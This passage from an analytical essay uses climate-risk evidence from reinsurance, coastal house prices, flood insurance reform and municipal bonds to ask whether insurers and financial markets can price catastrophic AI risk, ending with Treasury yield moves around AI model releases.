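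Yearly contracts are also less useful for AI risk than for climate risk. The climate changes little in a year, but if the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, it grows eightfold during a single policy. A property reinsurer usually has a good idea of what a hurricane cost before the next renewal, but liability claims arrive slowly, and a lawsuit over an AI failure may take years. Insurance Insider reports that data on AI liability claims have barely started to appear. An insurer might renew a policy several times before learning that the first premium was too low.

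### When thousands of clients depend on one model

If many clients use the same AI model, an insurer can estimate each client's risk accurately and still badly misjudge how much it could lose in a single year. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of an AI failure costing $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer will receive between 70 and 130 claims in nearly every year, and it can budget for about $100 million.

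Now suppose that 3,000 of the businesses use the same model, and that half of their risk comes from a fault that would hit all of them at once. Each business still has a 1 per cent chance of a loss, and the average yearly cost is still $100 million. But about once in 200 years, the insurer will owe an extra $3 billion. If investors want a 6 per cent return for keeping that much capital ready, the capital will cost $180 million a year, which is more than the expected claims. The insurer could avoid most of this cost by excluding failures of the shared model, but then the 3,000 businesses would have no cover if it failed.

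Kalinich told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Spreading the cover across countries would help much less than it does with natural disasters. A Florida hurricane does no damage in Japan, but a faulty model could harm customers in both places on the same day.

A global reinsurer might still sell some AI cover. Losses from a faulty model are unrelated to losses from hurricanes or earthquakes, so a modest amount would diversify its portfolio. Shared models limit how much AI cover it should sell, but do not make all of it unwise. This reasoning is weaker for a societal catastrophe, which might also destroy much of the value of the investments that reinsurers hold to pay claims.

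The Insurability Frontier paper identifies a more practical obstacle to selling AI catastrophe bonds. Some catastrophe bonds pay out when a measurement, such as wind speed, passes an agreed level, but nobody has found an equivalent measurement for AI. Outages and model withdrawals are easy to observe, but they could happen without causing large insured losses, and a subtle fault could cause large losses without an outage or withdrawal. The paper predicts that insurers will first lower coverage limits for losses that come from a shared supplier, or exclude those losses, and that bonds and a government backstop are possible later.

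People in the industry disagree about how soon such an event is likely. Insurance Insider's sources expected AI losses to build up gradually across many kinds of policy, without one dramatic event. CSIS is more worried about a single defect that spreads through thousands of companies. It argues that cyber losses are easier to contain because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. But CSIS also cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty software update disrupted companies around the world, so AI probably differs from ordinary software only in degree. If losses built up gradually, insurers could improve their estimates by learning from the early claims, but they would learn much less about a sudden failure that resembled none of those claims.

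### What an exclusion can tell outsiders

People may reasonably take an insurer's refusal to cover something as a warning. Insurers make money by accepting risks, so they have reason to turn one down only if they expect to lose money on it or cannot tell whether they will. If most insurers refused to cover AI at any price, governments would at least know that private insurers did not want to bear the losses.

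But an exclusion does not show how large the risk is. An insurer may exclude a danger because it could cause ruinous losses, or because the likely premiums would not cover the cost of assessing it. Ordinary lawsuits seem to explain much of the current interest in AI exclusions. American lawsuits involving generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a count cited by CSIS, and form CG 40 48 applies only to injuries such as defamation. Insurers would have good reason to file these exclusions even if they thought AI had no chance of causing a catastrophe.

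Exclusions also don't distinguish safer developers from less safe ones. The standard forms apply to generative AI whichever company's model a business uses, so a developer that spent a billion dollars on safety would not get its customers better terms. Most buyers of these policies are ordinary businesses, and OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees from the previous 12 months. Most of the cost of losing cover therefore falls on the businesses that use AI. They could put pressure on developers by switching to safer models, but they would have to find out for themselves which models are safer.

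The lack of an exclusion is even harder to interpret. In early 2026 many American insurers did not exclude AI from their policies because they were competing for customers, and some may not have known how much AI risk they were carrying, so customers should not take the lack of an exclusion as a sign of safety. Outsiders could learn far more if insurers covered one developer's models and refused another's, or charged different prices for them. Specialist cover has taken a small step in that direction. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its policies to an audit of the client, though the audit mainly describes that client's use of AI.

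### How the cyber insurance market developed

Optimists point out that cyber insurance also began with narrow policies and exclusions. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s and covered little beyond online content and software, with very low limits. During the 2000s and 2010s, the Insurance Services Office introduced exclusions that removed digital losses from ordinary liability policies, and specialist insurers sold separate cover for them. Large data breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 then gave insurers claims they could use to estimate prices. After the NotPetya attack exposed how much cyber risk was hidden in other policies, Lloyd's told insurers in 2019 to state clearly whether each policy covered it. Insurance Insider puts the separate cyber market at more than $15 billion in yearly premiums worldwide.

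On this reading, the exclusions of 2026 are an early stage in building an AI insurance market. An insurer that removes AI from its general policies can sell the cover separately, but must then price it. Some are already trying. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and underwriters at Beazley ask clients about their AI governance before offering cover. The Geneva Association's survey also suggests plenty of demand. More than two-thirds of the companies surveyed said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for insurance that included generative AI, although the association warns that such answers deserve caution.

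AI risk may be harder to separate from other risks than cyber risk was. An insurer can usually identify a ransomware attack as a distinct event. If a company uses AI to give advice or choose whom to hire, the output becomes part of the company's own conduct, and a mistake could lead to claims under several kinds of policy. Bill Pieroni of the technology company DXC told Insurance Insider that when the risk was cyber, insurers could "wall that off", but that AI would be a much deeper problem for them.

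The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, as insurers learned from many breaches that their customers survived. They could learn from chatbot errors and coding failures in the same way, and the Geneva Association expects these losses to become frequent enough for that in the medium term. But insurers could not learn to price engineered pandemics this way, because they could not wait for a series of them.

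A profitable market also did not guarantee better security. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in a 2025 study, reviewed by CSIS, that cyber insurance largely failed as a private regulator. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements unevenly, and often reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form, so that insurers do not have to build the record from their own claims. CSIS proposes a federal incident database modelled on the one for aviation safety. Either measure could shorten the 20 years considerably for ordinary failures, and reports of near misses might supply some of the missing evidence on how larger accidents begin.

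The market is likely to remain small for some time. Pieroni expects separate AI policies to bring in $1 billion a year in premiums by 2029. At that rate, insurers would need 50 years of premiums to cover a single $50 billion loss, even if they had no other claims or expenses.

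## Why home prices reflect climate risk only in part

A reinsurer that underestimates hurricane risk can raise its price the following year, but someone who overpays for a house by the sea may not find out for decades, and may have sold it by then. House prices are therefore a harder test of whether a market can price a slow and uncertain danger. The extent to which a future cost lowers an asset's price today is what economists call capitalisation. Most studies of coastal homes find some capitalisation of climate risk, but they disagree about how much. The reasons that prices reflect the risk only in part matter more for AI than the exact figure.

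### Comparing homes that differ only in risk

Researchers cannot measure the effect of flood risk just by comparing the prices of exposed and safe homes, because exposed homes tend to be close to the water and people pay a lot to live there. *The Effect of Insurance Premiums on the Housing Market and Climate Risk* (Ge, Lam and Lewis) cites a review in which estimates for the prices of homes in high-risk flood zones ranged from 76 per cent below those of comparable homes to 61 per cent above them. Flood risk does not make a house more valuable, so the highest estimates must include the value of a beach, a view or something else that buyers like.

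*Disaster on the Horizon* (Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis, 2017) found that homes exposed to sea-level rise sold for 6.6 per cent less than nearly identical unexposed homes. It used more than 460,000 sales between 2007 and 2016, all within a quarter of a mile of the coast. A home counted as exposed if six feet of sea-level rise would put it under water at the highest tide. The paper compared exposed homes with unexposed homes of the same type and number of bedrooms that sold in the same month and zip code. The homes also had to be in the same 200-foot band of distance from the shore and the same two-metre band of elevation. Within such a group, small differences in elevation can change the expected date of flooding by more than a century.

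The discount was larger for homes that the sea would reach sooner. By assuming that flooding would destroy a home's whole value, Bernstein and colleagues also worked out when buyers seemed to expect it.

| Sea-level rise that would flood the home | Discount | Years until buyers seem to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 foot | 14.7% | 78 |
| 2–3 feet | 13.8% | 80 |
| 4–5 feet | 7.8% | 101 |
| 6 feet | 4.4% | 122 |

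These dates fit the official projections of the time, although the dates depend on several rough assumptions. Rents for exposed homes were no lower, which suggests that hidden defects in low-lying homes didn't cause the discount, because tenants would have paid less for those defects too. The discount remained when the researchers left out homes with waterfront views and areas with recent floods.

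Murfin and Spiegel (2020) found no significant price discount for homes that the sea will reach sooner, and their estimates left room for only a small one. They compared homes that stand at the same height above high tide today, some on coasts where the land is sinking and others where it is rising. The sea will reach the homes on sinking land sooner, so buyers who cared about this would pay less for them.

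Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis (2020), in *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices*, think both results could be right. Sinking land is common in places such as Texas and Louisiana, where many people doubt climate change, so Murfin and Spiegel's comparison relies heavily on buyers who do not expect the sea to rise.

Buyers could also believe the forecasts but care little about such a distant loss. If the sea will destroy a house in 100 years, its owners get a century of use from it. At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, the years after that are worth about 8 per cent of today's price, but at 5 per cent they are worth less than 1 per cent. A small price discount therefore doesn't prove that buyers have ignored the danger.

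Other studies remove the effect of the view in different ways. *Sea Level Rise and Home Prices*, a study of Long Island, compares repeat sales of the same homes, so that lasting advantages such as the view cancel out. Between 2000 and 2017, exposed homes gained 0.8 percentage points a year less than others, which would add up to a gap of about 13 per cent over the period. Bézy (2025), in *Real estate wealth inequality and exposure to natural disasters*, compares French homes on the ground floor with homes higher up, both inside and outside flood zones. Neighbours on different floors share the same street and beach, but floods do most of their damage on the ground floor. French insurance pools the cost of disasters across the country, so differences in premiums should not distort the comparison much.

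The French and American studies differ on which buyers pay less for risky homes. Bernstein and colleagues found a discount of about 10 per cent when the buyer did not plan to live in the home, and roughly none when the buyer did. They concluded that investors and second-home buyers were more sophisticated. Bézy found that people who lived in their homes paid less for risky ones, while landlords and owners of second homes did not. One possible reason, which he does not test, is that the risk threatens a smaller share of an absentee owner's property. In the most dangerous areas, the expected flood damage is about 20 per cent of a home's value but only 2.5 to 4 per cent of an absentee owner's total property. An investor with many homes may therefore know how to assess the risk but have little reason to do so.

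Phan and Weitzel (2025), in *Sea Level Rise and Effects on House Prices*, also find that homes facing earlier flooding sell for less, and infer that buyers look far ahead. Some clearly do, but the same average discount can arise when some buyers demand a large reduction and others demand none. The price of each home then depends on which kind of buyer gets it.

### When buyers disagree about the danger

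In a March 2017 Gallup poll, 42 per cent of Americans thought global warming would seriously threaten their way of life, and 57 per cent did not. To test whether this disagreement affects prices, Baldauf and colleagues combined sales records for more than ten million homes with sea-level projections and county surveys of belief in climate change. Where the share of believers was one standard deviation above the national average, homes that the sea was projected to cover sold for about 7 per cent less. This does not show which group valued the homes correctly, since believers could be overreacting, sceptics underreacting, or both.

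Sceptics could close the price gap by buying the cheaper homes in worried neighbourhoods. Baldauf and colleagues suggest that they stay where they are because people like to live among neighbours who share their views.

Bakkensen and Barrage (2017), in *Flood Risk Belief Heterogeneity and Coastal Home Price Dynamics*, explain why exposed homes tend to end up with the people who worry least. In their model, the most that someone will pay for a coastal home is

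P = β(e + ξ − πδ + E[P′])

Here e is the yearly benefit of owning any home instead of renting, and ξ is the extra pleasure of living by the water. π is the buyer's own estimate of the yearly chance of a flood, and δ is the damage a flood would do. E[P′] is the price she expects she could sell for next year, and β adjusts for the wait. The last buyer needed to fill all the homes sets the market price.

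In an invented example, a town has 1,000 coastal homes, each worth $500,000 to anyone who ignores flooding. Realists subtract $60,000 for the risk and optimists subtract $20,000. If there are 1,200 optimists, they compete until the price reaches $480,000, and no realist buys. Adding another 10,000 realists would not change the price. If there are only 800 optimists, realists have to buy the other 200 homes, and the price drops to $440,000. In the full model, people also differ in how much they enjoy living near the water, so some realists buy even when optimists outnumber the homes.

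Realists can do little to correct the price. An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, but nobody can do that with a house. A realist may even knowingly overpay, because her offer depends partly on what she expects an optimist to pay her later.

To test whether people sort themselves this way, Bakkensen and Barrage sent interviewers door to door in Rhode Island in 2017. Forty per cent of residents in official high-risk flood zones said they were "not at all" worried about a flood in the next ten years. Flood-zone residents' worry averaged 3.7 on a ten-point scale, while people outside the zones averaged 5.6 when thinking about the risk to a coastal home. Coastal residents put their own chance of a flood within ten years at 21 per cent on average, while a flood model estimated 37 per cent. Flood-zone residents did not expect the government or insurers to cover more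 of the damage than others did, so expectations of compensation do not explain why they worried less.

The survey had only 187 interviews, and about one household in eight responded, but it measured beliefs about flooding directly, unlike the county opinion surveys. In *Going Underwater*, Bakkensen and Barrage put the answers into a model and estimate that coastal homes in the area cost 6 to 13 per cent more than they would if everyone accepted the scientific forecasts. The lower figure assumes strong global climate policy. Both figures depend on the model as well as the interviews. The estimate of more than 50 per cent for Charleston, South Carolina, is much less reliable, because it extrapolates from Rhode Island using general opinions about climate change.

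### How mortgages pass the risk on

Even a pessimist may buy an exposed home if someone else will bear much of the loss. Suppose she buys a $500,000 house with $50,000 of her own money and a $450,000 mortgage. If the sea ruins the house and she stops paying, she loses her deposit and whatever she has repaid, and the lender is left with a nearly worthless property. The owners of an AI developer are in a similar position if they can lose only what they invested.

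Bakkensen, Phan and Wong (2024), in *Leveraging the Disagreement on Climate Change*, found evidence of this in home sales along the US East Coast from 2001 to 2016. Homes exposed to flooding sold at a 6 per cent discount, and at about 10 per cent when the buyer came from a county that worried more about climate change. Buyers of exposed homes were also about two percentage points more likely to take out a mortgage. This difference was larger among buyers likely to be pessimistic about climate change, who also tended to choose 30-year loans over shorter ones. Standard theory predicts the reverse, that optimists borrow most. But a longer loan leaves more debt outstanding when a flood comes, so the option to default is worth more to a buyer who expects one soon.

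Lenders seem willing to make these loans partly because they can sell them, and a lender who will soon sell a loan has little reason to study its flood risk. The borrowing pattern was strongest for mortgages small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. According to the University of Oregon's *CAS economist shows the impact of climate change on US housing*, these government-backed companies, which buy and guarantee home loans, may not take a property's location into account when they price mortgages, so the risk spreads through the financial system.

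### What happened when flood insurance became dearer

Most American flood insurance comes from a federal programme that has long charged some owners too little. As of 2014, it subsidised about one policy in five, charging those owners less than half the full price on average. A buyer who pays a low premium has little reason to investigate the home's flood risk.

In 2013, the government began to phase out subsidies for homes in high-risk zones that were built before the first local flood maps. Ge and colleagues used this reform to measure the effect, since it changed the subsidies without providing new information about flood risk. They examined four million sales from 2009 to 2018 and compared how the price gap between older and newer homes changed after the reform in high-risk and low-risk zones. This comparison should cancel out general trends in the value of old houses or of risky areas.

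The affected homes lost about 2 per cent of their value, and most of the fall was in homes exposed to future sea-level rise. Prices did not become more sensitive to short-term flood risk, perhaps because buyers already understood it. Losing the subsidy does not fully explain the fall. Federal insurance covers at most $250,000, so a house that would cost $600,000 to rebuild should lose no more subsidy than one that would cost $400,000. Yet prices fell further for homes with higher rebuilding costs, even above that limit. Ge and colleagues infer that higher insurance bills made buyers reconsider the risk of damage that the insurance would not cover.

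Some earlier studies of the same reform found no clear effect on prices. Ge and colleagues point out that those studies compared all high-risk homes with low-risk ones, and that average premiums in the two groups did not diverge until about 2016. The comparison by Ge and colleagues is more convincing because it isolates the homes whose subsidies were ending.

The reform also made owners more likely to rebuild the affected homes, especially where the short-term flood risk was high. Newer houses usually withstand floods better. Fewer buyers took out mortgages, because a lender would have required them to buy the more expensive insurance.

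### Why a flood moves prices only for a while

A flood can make people aware of a danger they had ignored. Bakkensen and Barrage report that after a flood, the prices of nearby at-risk homes that escaped damage typically fall by 5 to 20 per cent. In studies that follow the homes for longer, prices usually recover within four to ten years. They also summarise a 2014 study by Gallagher, which found that purchases of flood insurance rise sharply after a flood and return to their earlier level within a decade.

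Economists call this salience, the extent to which a risk holds people's attention. It differs from ordinary learning. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her yearly flood risk is 4 per cent and an 80 per cent chance that it is 1 per cent. A flood is four times as likely if the higher figure is true, so after one she should raise the 20 per cent to 50. A year without a flood is only slightly more likely if the lower figure is true, so she should still be at about 42 per cent after ten dry years, and it would take around 45 to get back to 20. People who drop their insurance within a decade are giving the old flood much less weight than they should.

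Memories of flooding may also fade because residents move away. In Rhode Island, people who had been through a flood worried more about the next one, and coastal residents who were very worried were more likely to plan to sell within five years. If they sell to people who are more optimistic about flood risk, fewer residents will remember past floods.

Freddie Mac (2022) found that exposed Florida homes, including those outside the official floodplain, sold at a significant discount after Hurricane Irma in 2017. It had no data on storm damage, so part of the discount may reflect damage to the homes. Homes that did not flood provide better evidence for salience.

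### Florida, where sales fell before prices

In *Neglected No More*, Keys and Mulder (2022) studied what happens while buyers are changing their minds about climate risk. They compared Florida neighbourhoods within half a mile of the coast, using more than 1.4 million sales from 2001 to 2019. Six feet of sea-level rise would cover over 70 per cent of the developed land in the more exposed group and under 10 per cent in the less exposed group. They compared whole neighbourhoods instead of individual homes partly because a dry house loses much of its appeal if the road to it floods.

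Until 2012, sales in the two groups of neighbourhoods moved together. Then Hurricane Sandy and a series of alarming forecasts drew attention to sea-level rise. Between 2013 and 2016, sales in the most exposed neighbourhoods fell by about 20 per cent relative to the others, but prices in both groups kept rising at the same rate. Relative prices in the most exposed neighbourhoods began to decline only after 2016, and by 2019 they were down about 5 per cent.

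Sellers kept asking as much as their less exposed neighbours while buyers withdrew, so unsold homes accumulated. Cash purchases fell about as much as mortgaged ones, so lenders probably did not cause the decline by refusing credit. Keys reports that in a model where sellers take time to absorb bad news, buyers wanted a 6.7 per cent discount by 2019 to accept the risk. That discount implies buyers expected the sea to cover these homes 20 years earlier than prices alone suggest.

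Bernstein and colleagues compared homes within the same zip code across the country and found that sales of exposed homes rose relative to sales of other homes after the new forecasts. This seems to contradict the Florida study, but a comparison within a zip code will miss most of the effect if buyers avoid the whole neighbourhood.

By 2016, thousands of buyers worried about rising seas had stopped buying homes in Florida, but prices did not yet reflect their concern. In a market where people disagree, a change of opinion can show up in the number of sales years before it shows up in prices. The same may be true of AI insurance, where a worried insurer may refuse cover without ever quoting a higher premium.

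### What a yearly bill does to the value of a house

Forecasts took years to affect home prices in Florida, but insurance premiums seem to have affected prices faster. Keys reports that more expensive reinsurance added nearly $300 to the average yearly premium in the most exposed zip codes by 2023, and that it reduced home values by an average of $8,400.

An extra $300 a year can plausibly take thousands of dollars off a house. Someone with $6,000 in an account that pays 5 per cent could withdraw $300 every year for ever. At that discount rate, a buyer should therefore pay $6,000 less for a house with a permanent extra bill of $300:

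$300 ÷ 0.05 = $6,000

The $8,400 is 40 per cent more than this, but that doesn't show that buyers overreacted by 40 per cent, because the $300 applies only to the most exposed places, while the $8,400 is an average fall in home values. If that average includes homes whose premiums rose by less than $300, buyers reacted to each dollar of premium even more strongly than the comparison suggests.

Later figures from the same research show the most exposed places separately. Brown and Rojanasakul (2025), writing in the *New York Times*, report that dearer reinsurance lowered home values by $43,900 in the most exposed tenth and by $20,500 in the top quarter. These falls are a better match for the $300, although they come from a newer version of the study with an extra year of data. The effect of $300 depends on how long buyers expect to pay it:

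| What buyers expect of the extra $300 a year | Fall in value at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|
| It lasts three years | About $800 |
| It lasts for ever | $6,000 |
| It lasts for ever and grows by 4% a year | $30,000 |

To justify a fall of $43,900, buyers would have to expect the extra cost to grow by slightly more than 4 per cent a year for ever. That is possible, since Keys and Mulder found larger effects on home prices in areas where the climate risk was rising. The extra cost may also have changed people's minds about the danger, as the end of flood subsidies seems to have done. Mulder (2024) adds that owners may have bought less cover or had trouble finding an insurer or a mortgage, and calls the implied capitalisation "high (albeit noisy)", so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

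Buyers may also have overreacted. Reinsurance became cheaper in 2025 and 2026, and if the earlier price increase proves temporary, a fall of more than $40,000 was far too large. Most owners did not see their homes lose value, however. Mulder found that homes exposed to catastrophes still gained more than $150,000 between 2020 and 2023. The estimated losses are the additional gains those homes would have made if insurance had been cheaper.

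Daryl Fairweather, chief economist of the property company Redfin, sees the same difference among its customers. At an event recorded in Brookings' *How Can Climate Risks Be Included in Real Estate Values* (2026), she said that higher insurance costs would motivate people much more than a risk score would. Buyers look first at a home's monthly cost, because that decides whether they can get the loan. She also said that most buyers learn the price of insurance only after making an offer, which is often too late for it to affect what they offer.

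### How much remains unpriced

The most recent review, *Managing Unpriced Climate Risks in US Housing Markets* (July 2026), concludes that American house prices still do not fully reflect climate risk. It warns that unpriced risk encourages building in dangerous places and that values could fall suddenly when buyers change their minds. It adds that correcting prices could hurt poorer households, and recommends acting gradually, including by providing better information and reducing subsidies for development in risky areas.

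In *Unpriced Climate Risk and the Potential Consequences of Overvaluation in US Housing*, Gourevitch and Nolte estimate that unpriced flood risk inflates US home values by $121 billion to $237 billion, depending on the discount rate. Keys values the whole US housing market at about $48 trillion, so the overvaluation is at most about 0.5 per cent of the total. But it is concentrated in coastal counties where people worry less about climate change and sellers do not have to disclose flood risk, so a national index could look almost perfectly accurate even if homes in some towns were badly overpriced.

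### What carries over to AI

Many homeowners pay too much for homes exposed to flooding, even though they have strong reasons to price the risk correctly and can look up maps and forecasts of it. A house is usually the largest thing they own, and they may be inside when it floods. If people can misprice a danger to their own homes for years, a frontier developer is unlikely to account fully for a danger that falls mainly on strangers.

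AI developers have some advantages over homeowners. They employ people who understand their systems far better than a typical buyer understands flood models, and professional investors can bet against the shares of publicly traded developers. But knowledge helps only those who would bear the loss. The French landlords had relatively little to lose from any one flood, and the American lenders who could sell their loans had even less to lose.

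The sorting that Bakkensen and Barrage found in Rhode Island probably happens in AI too. People who think frontier AI is extremely dangerous are less likely to found a developer or invest in one, so people who worry less make more of the decisions. The match is imperfect, because some people join developers hoping to make the technology safer. Still, a developer needs only enough optimistic investors to pay for its next model. As in the town with 1,200 optimists, even a large number of worried people outside the market may not affect the price.

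If public attention to AI follows the same pattern as demand for flood insurance, a serious accident would increase demand for insurance and safety, but much of that demand would fade within a few years. A legal requirement passed soon after the accident could outlast the public's interest, while voluntary purchases probably would not.

The housing evidence also suggests, more hopefully, that insurance can make prices reflect a risk that buyers doubt. Public forecasts of sea level rise had limited effects on many buyers, but higher insurance premiums lowered prices without any new forecast. A homeowner who thinks climate change is a hoax still has to pay the premium. Bakkensen and Barrage argue that if the law required every exposed owner to buy flood insurance at a fair price, homes would sell for roughly what they were worth, whatever their owners believed. Compulsory AI insurance could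 likewise impose a cost on founders who dismissed the idea of catastrophe. The rebuilding after the 2013 reform suggests that such costs can change behavior as well as prices.

For that to work, the bill has to be large compared with what the owner has at stake. An extra $300 a year, paid for ever, has a present value of $6,000, or 1.5 per cent of the value of a $400,000 house. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover might cost $30 million a year at the top of the range that insurers gave Trout. Paid for ever, that would have a present value of $600 million, or 0.03 per cent of the value of a developer worth $1.75 trillion. The homeowner's bill is more than 40 times larger relative to the value of the asset.

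The government would also have to enforce the requirement. Federal law requires flood insurance for most mortgaged homes in high-risk zones, yet by some estimates only 30 to 50 per cent of the buildings there have it. Homeowners objected when the 2013 reform raised premiums, and Congress reversed part of the reform in 2014. Frontier developers would have the same reason to seek relief, and far more money to lobby for it.

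## What bond and share prices show

Professional investors should be better at pricing flood risk than home buyers, who get little practice because most buy only a few homes in their lives. Investors trade every day and can spread their money over thousands of assets. Municipal bonds, which American towns and school districts sell to borrow money, offer a way to check whether investors price this risk. If rising seas drive residents away, a school district collects less property tax and may be unable to repay its debts in full. Investors who expect this will demand a higher yield, the yearly return from holding a bond until the borrower repays it.

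*Sea Level Rise Exposure and Municipal Bond Yields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) compares bonds from school districts in the same county at the same time. Districts more exposed to sea-level rise paid no clear penalty in higher yields through 2012, but they did from 2013. In 2015, a district paid about 5.3 basis points (0.053 percentage points) more if six feet of sea-level rise would reach an extra tenth of its properties. On $10 million of debt, that is about $5,300 a year.

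In a standard model of default, the premium would make sense if investors thought the tax revenue behind the bonds was worth 2.4 to 5.6 per cent less, or was 1.6 to 2.9 per cent more volatile. Neither implies widespread defaults. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think volatility mattered more, because adjusting for local house prices left the premium unchanged, and the premium followed the spread of scientists' forecasts more closely than the middle forecast. Bond investors, like reinsurers, seem to have charged for uncertainty.

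Bond prices reacted sooner than Florida's house prices. The bond premium appeared in 2013, the same year Florida buyers began to stay away, but house prices slipped only after 2016. The premium was also larger in states where residents worried more about climate change, so local opinion seems to affect the bond market too. Investors appear to look less far ahead when the risk is wildfire. *Wildfire risk and municipal bond yields* (2026) finds a premium of about 3.6 basis points in places with one standard deviation more risk, but none on bonds longer than 15 years.

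Nobody knows the correct premium, and many professionals suspect that the market premium is too low. For *What do you think about climate finance?*, Stroebel and Wurgler (2021) surveyed 861 finance academics, practitioners and public officials.

| Market | Prices reflect climate risk too little | Prices reflect it too much |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 60% | 3% |
| Property | 67% | 1% |
| Insurance | 42% | 2% |

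Among practitioners, 73 per cent thought climate risk was underpriced, compared with 51 per cent of academics. Only 7.5 per cent of the people contacted replied, and they were probably more interested in the subject than the rest, but even respondents with little concern about climate change tended to think the risk was underpriced. The evidence suggests that professionals charged something for the risk somewhat sooner than home buyers did, but many of them doubted that prices reflected it fully.

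Anyone who looks for AI risk in bond yields could mistake the effects of a recession for it, as may have happened in an earlier study of municipal bonds. Painter (2020) reported that investors had been charging for flood risk since 2007. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-examined his sample and found that the effect was largest in 2009 and faded after the recession. The financial crisis may simply have hit the cities at risk from the sea hardest.

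### Thirty model releases

Researchers studying climate risk could compare neighbouring school districts as borrowers. An AI catastrophe could hit every borrower at once, so economists have instead compared prices on different dates. Andrews and Farboodi chose the days when leading laboratories released new models, assuming that investors learn something from these releases about how fast AI is advancing. They looked mainly at US government bonds because the payments don't depend on any AI company's profits.

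The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the companies most consistently near the top of a public leaderboard where users compare models' answers. Andrews and Farboodi followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, about six weeks on each side. They also tried a window of 15 days on each side. They began before the release because news leaks; the evaluation group METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. More than half of the releases came in 2025, when the windows overlap heavily, so in their main estimates they treat a day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day.

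Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. The decline usually started 10 to 15 trading days beforehand. Yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the decline.

Bond yields move for many reasons, and 30 dates is a small sample. One test replaced the real dates with random ones from the same years, 5,000 times, to see how often chance produced an equally large change. A second test kept the real dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It preserved the gaps between releases, because one laboratory's release may prompt another's, but had to exclude releases after early July 2025.

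Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. They counted a release as good news if the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around that time. By this measure, 17 releases were good news and the other 13 were bad. The table gives the probability of seeing a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

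| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results are significant at the usual 0.05 level for the shorter window and the good-news releases, and weaker elsewhere. Yields also fell more in the shorter window when the forecast moved further forward, but this relationship disappeared in the longer one.

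Another event could have driven the result. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, collapsed four days before GPT-4 came out, and bank failures send investors into government bonds. Yields still fell around good-news releases when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, though the fall was not always statistically significant. At long maturities, the pattern also remained after they adjusted for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

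### Why the fall is a puzzle

In the interest-rate formula that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use, a higher chance of extinction and faster growth both raise real yields. If a new AI model led investors to raise their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, real yields should rise by about 10 basis points. Instead, real yields fell by roughly that much when AI seemed to be advancing faster.

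Taken literally, the simple model implies that the average release either lowered investors' expectations of growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth adds up to about 1.5 points, most of the 2 per cent a year that a rich economy might normally expect. The fall in the chance of an extreme outcome adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have needed to put that chance at 2.9 per cent a year or more before ChatGPT appeared. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

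Expectations of extreme outcomes cannot explain the whole change. Fear of extinction, for example, should not alter the ratio between the prices of two bonds due in the same year. Yet around the releases, ordinary Treasury bonds with about nine or more years to run became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones. Investors may have come to expect less inflation in the long run.

The fall in yields doesn't show that investors felt safer, either. Suppose a release makes them slightly more afraid of extinction, which adds 5 basis points to yields, and much keener to hold safe assets, which subtracts 15. Yields then fall by 10 basis points even though investors are more afraid.

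### Other reasons for yields to fall

People who expect AI to threaten their wages may save more now, and much of that saving goes into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a 2026 model by Maresca in which AI makes the economy grow faster but shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who mainly hold safe bonds expect to become poorer, so they accept a lower return. In a related model by Ricardo Caballero, the gains go to wealthy households, who save much of them and push interest rates down. Either mechanism could make yields fall while growth rises.

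The bond manager PIMCO also favours cautious saving as an explanation. It added up the changes in markets' expected real interest rate for the five-year period starting five years later, across 43 days of major releases since January 2023. The rate fell by about one percentage point in total on those days, although it rose by about one point over the whole period. PIMCO estimates that around half of the fall in long-term yields came from a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for locking in a rate for years. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, by contrast, greater uncertainty about growth explains almost none of the fall. PIMCO sells bond funds, so its conclusion that AI may be good for bonds suits its business.

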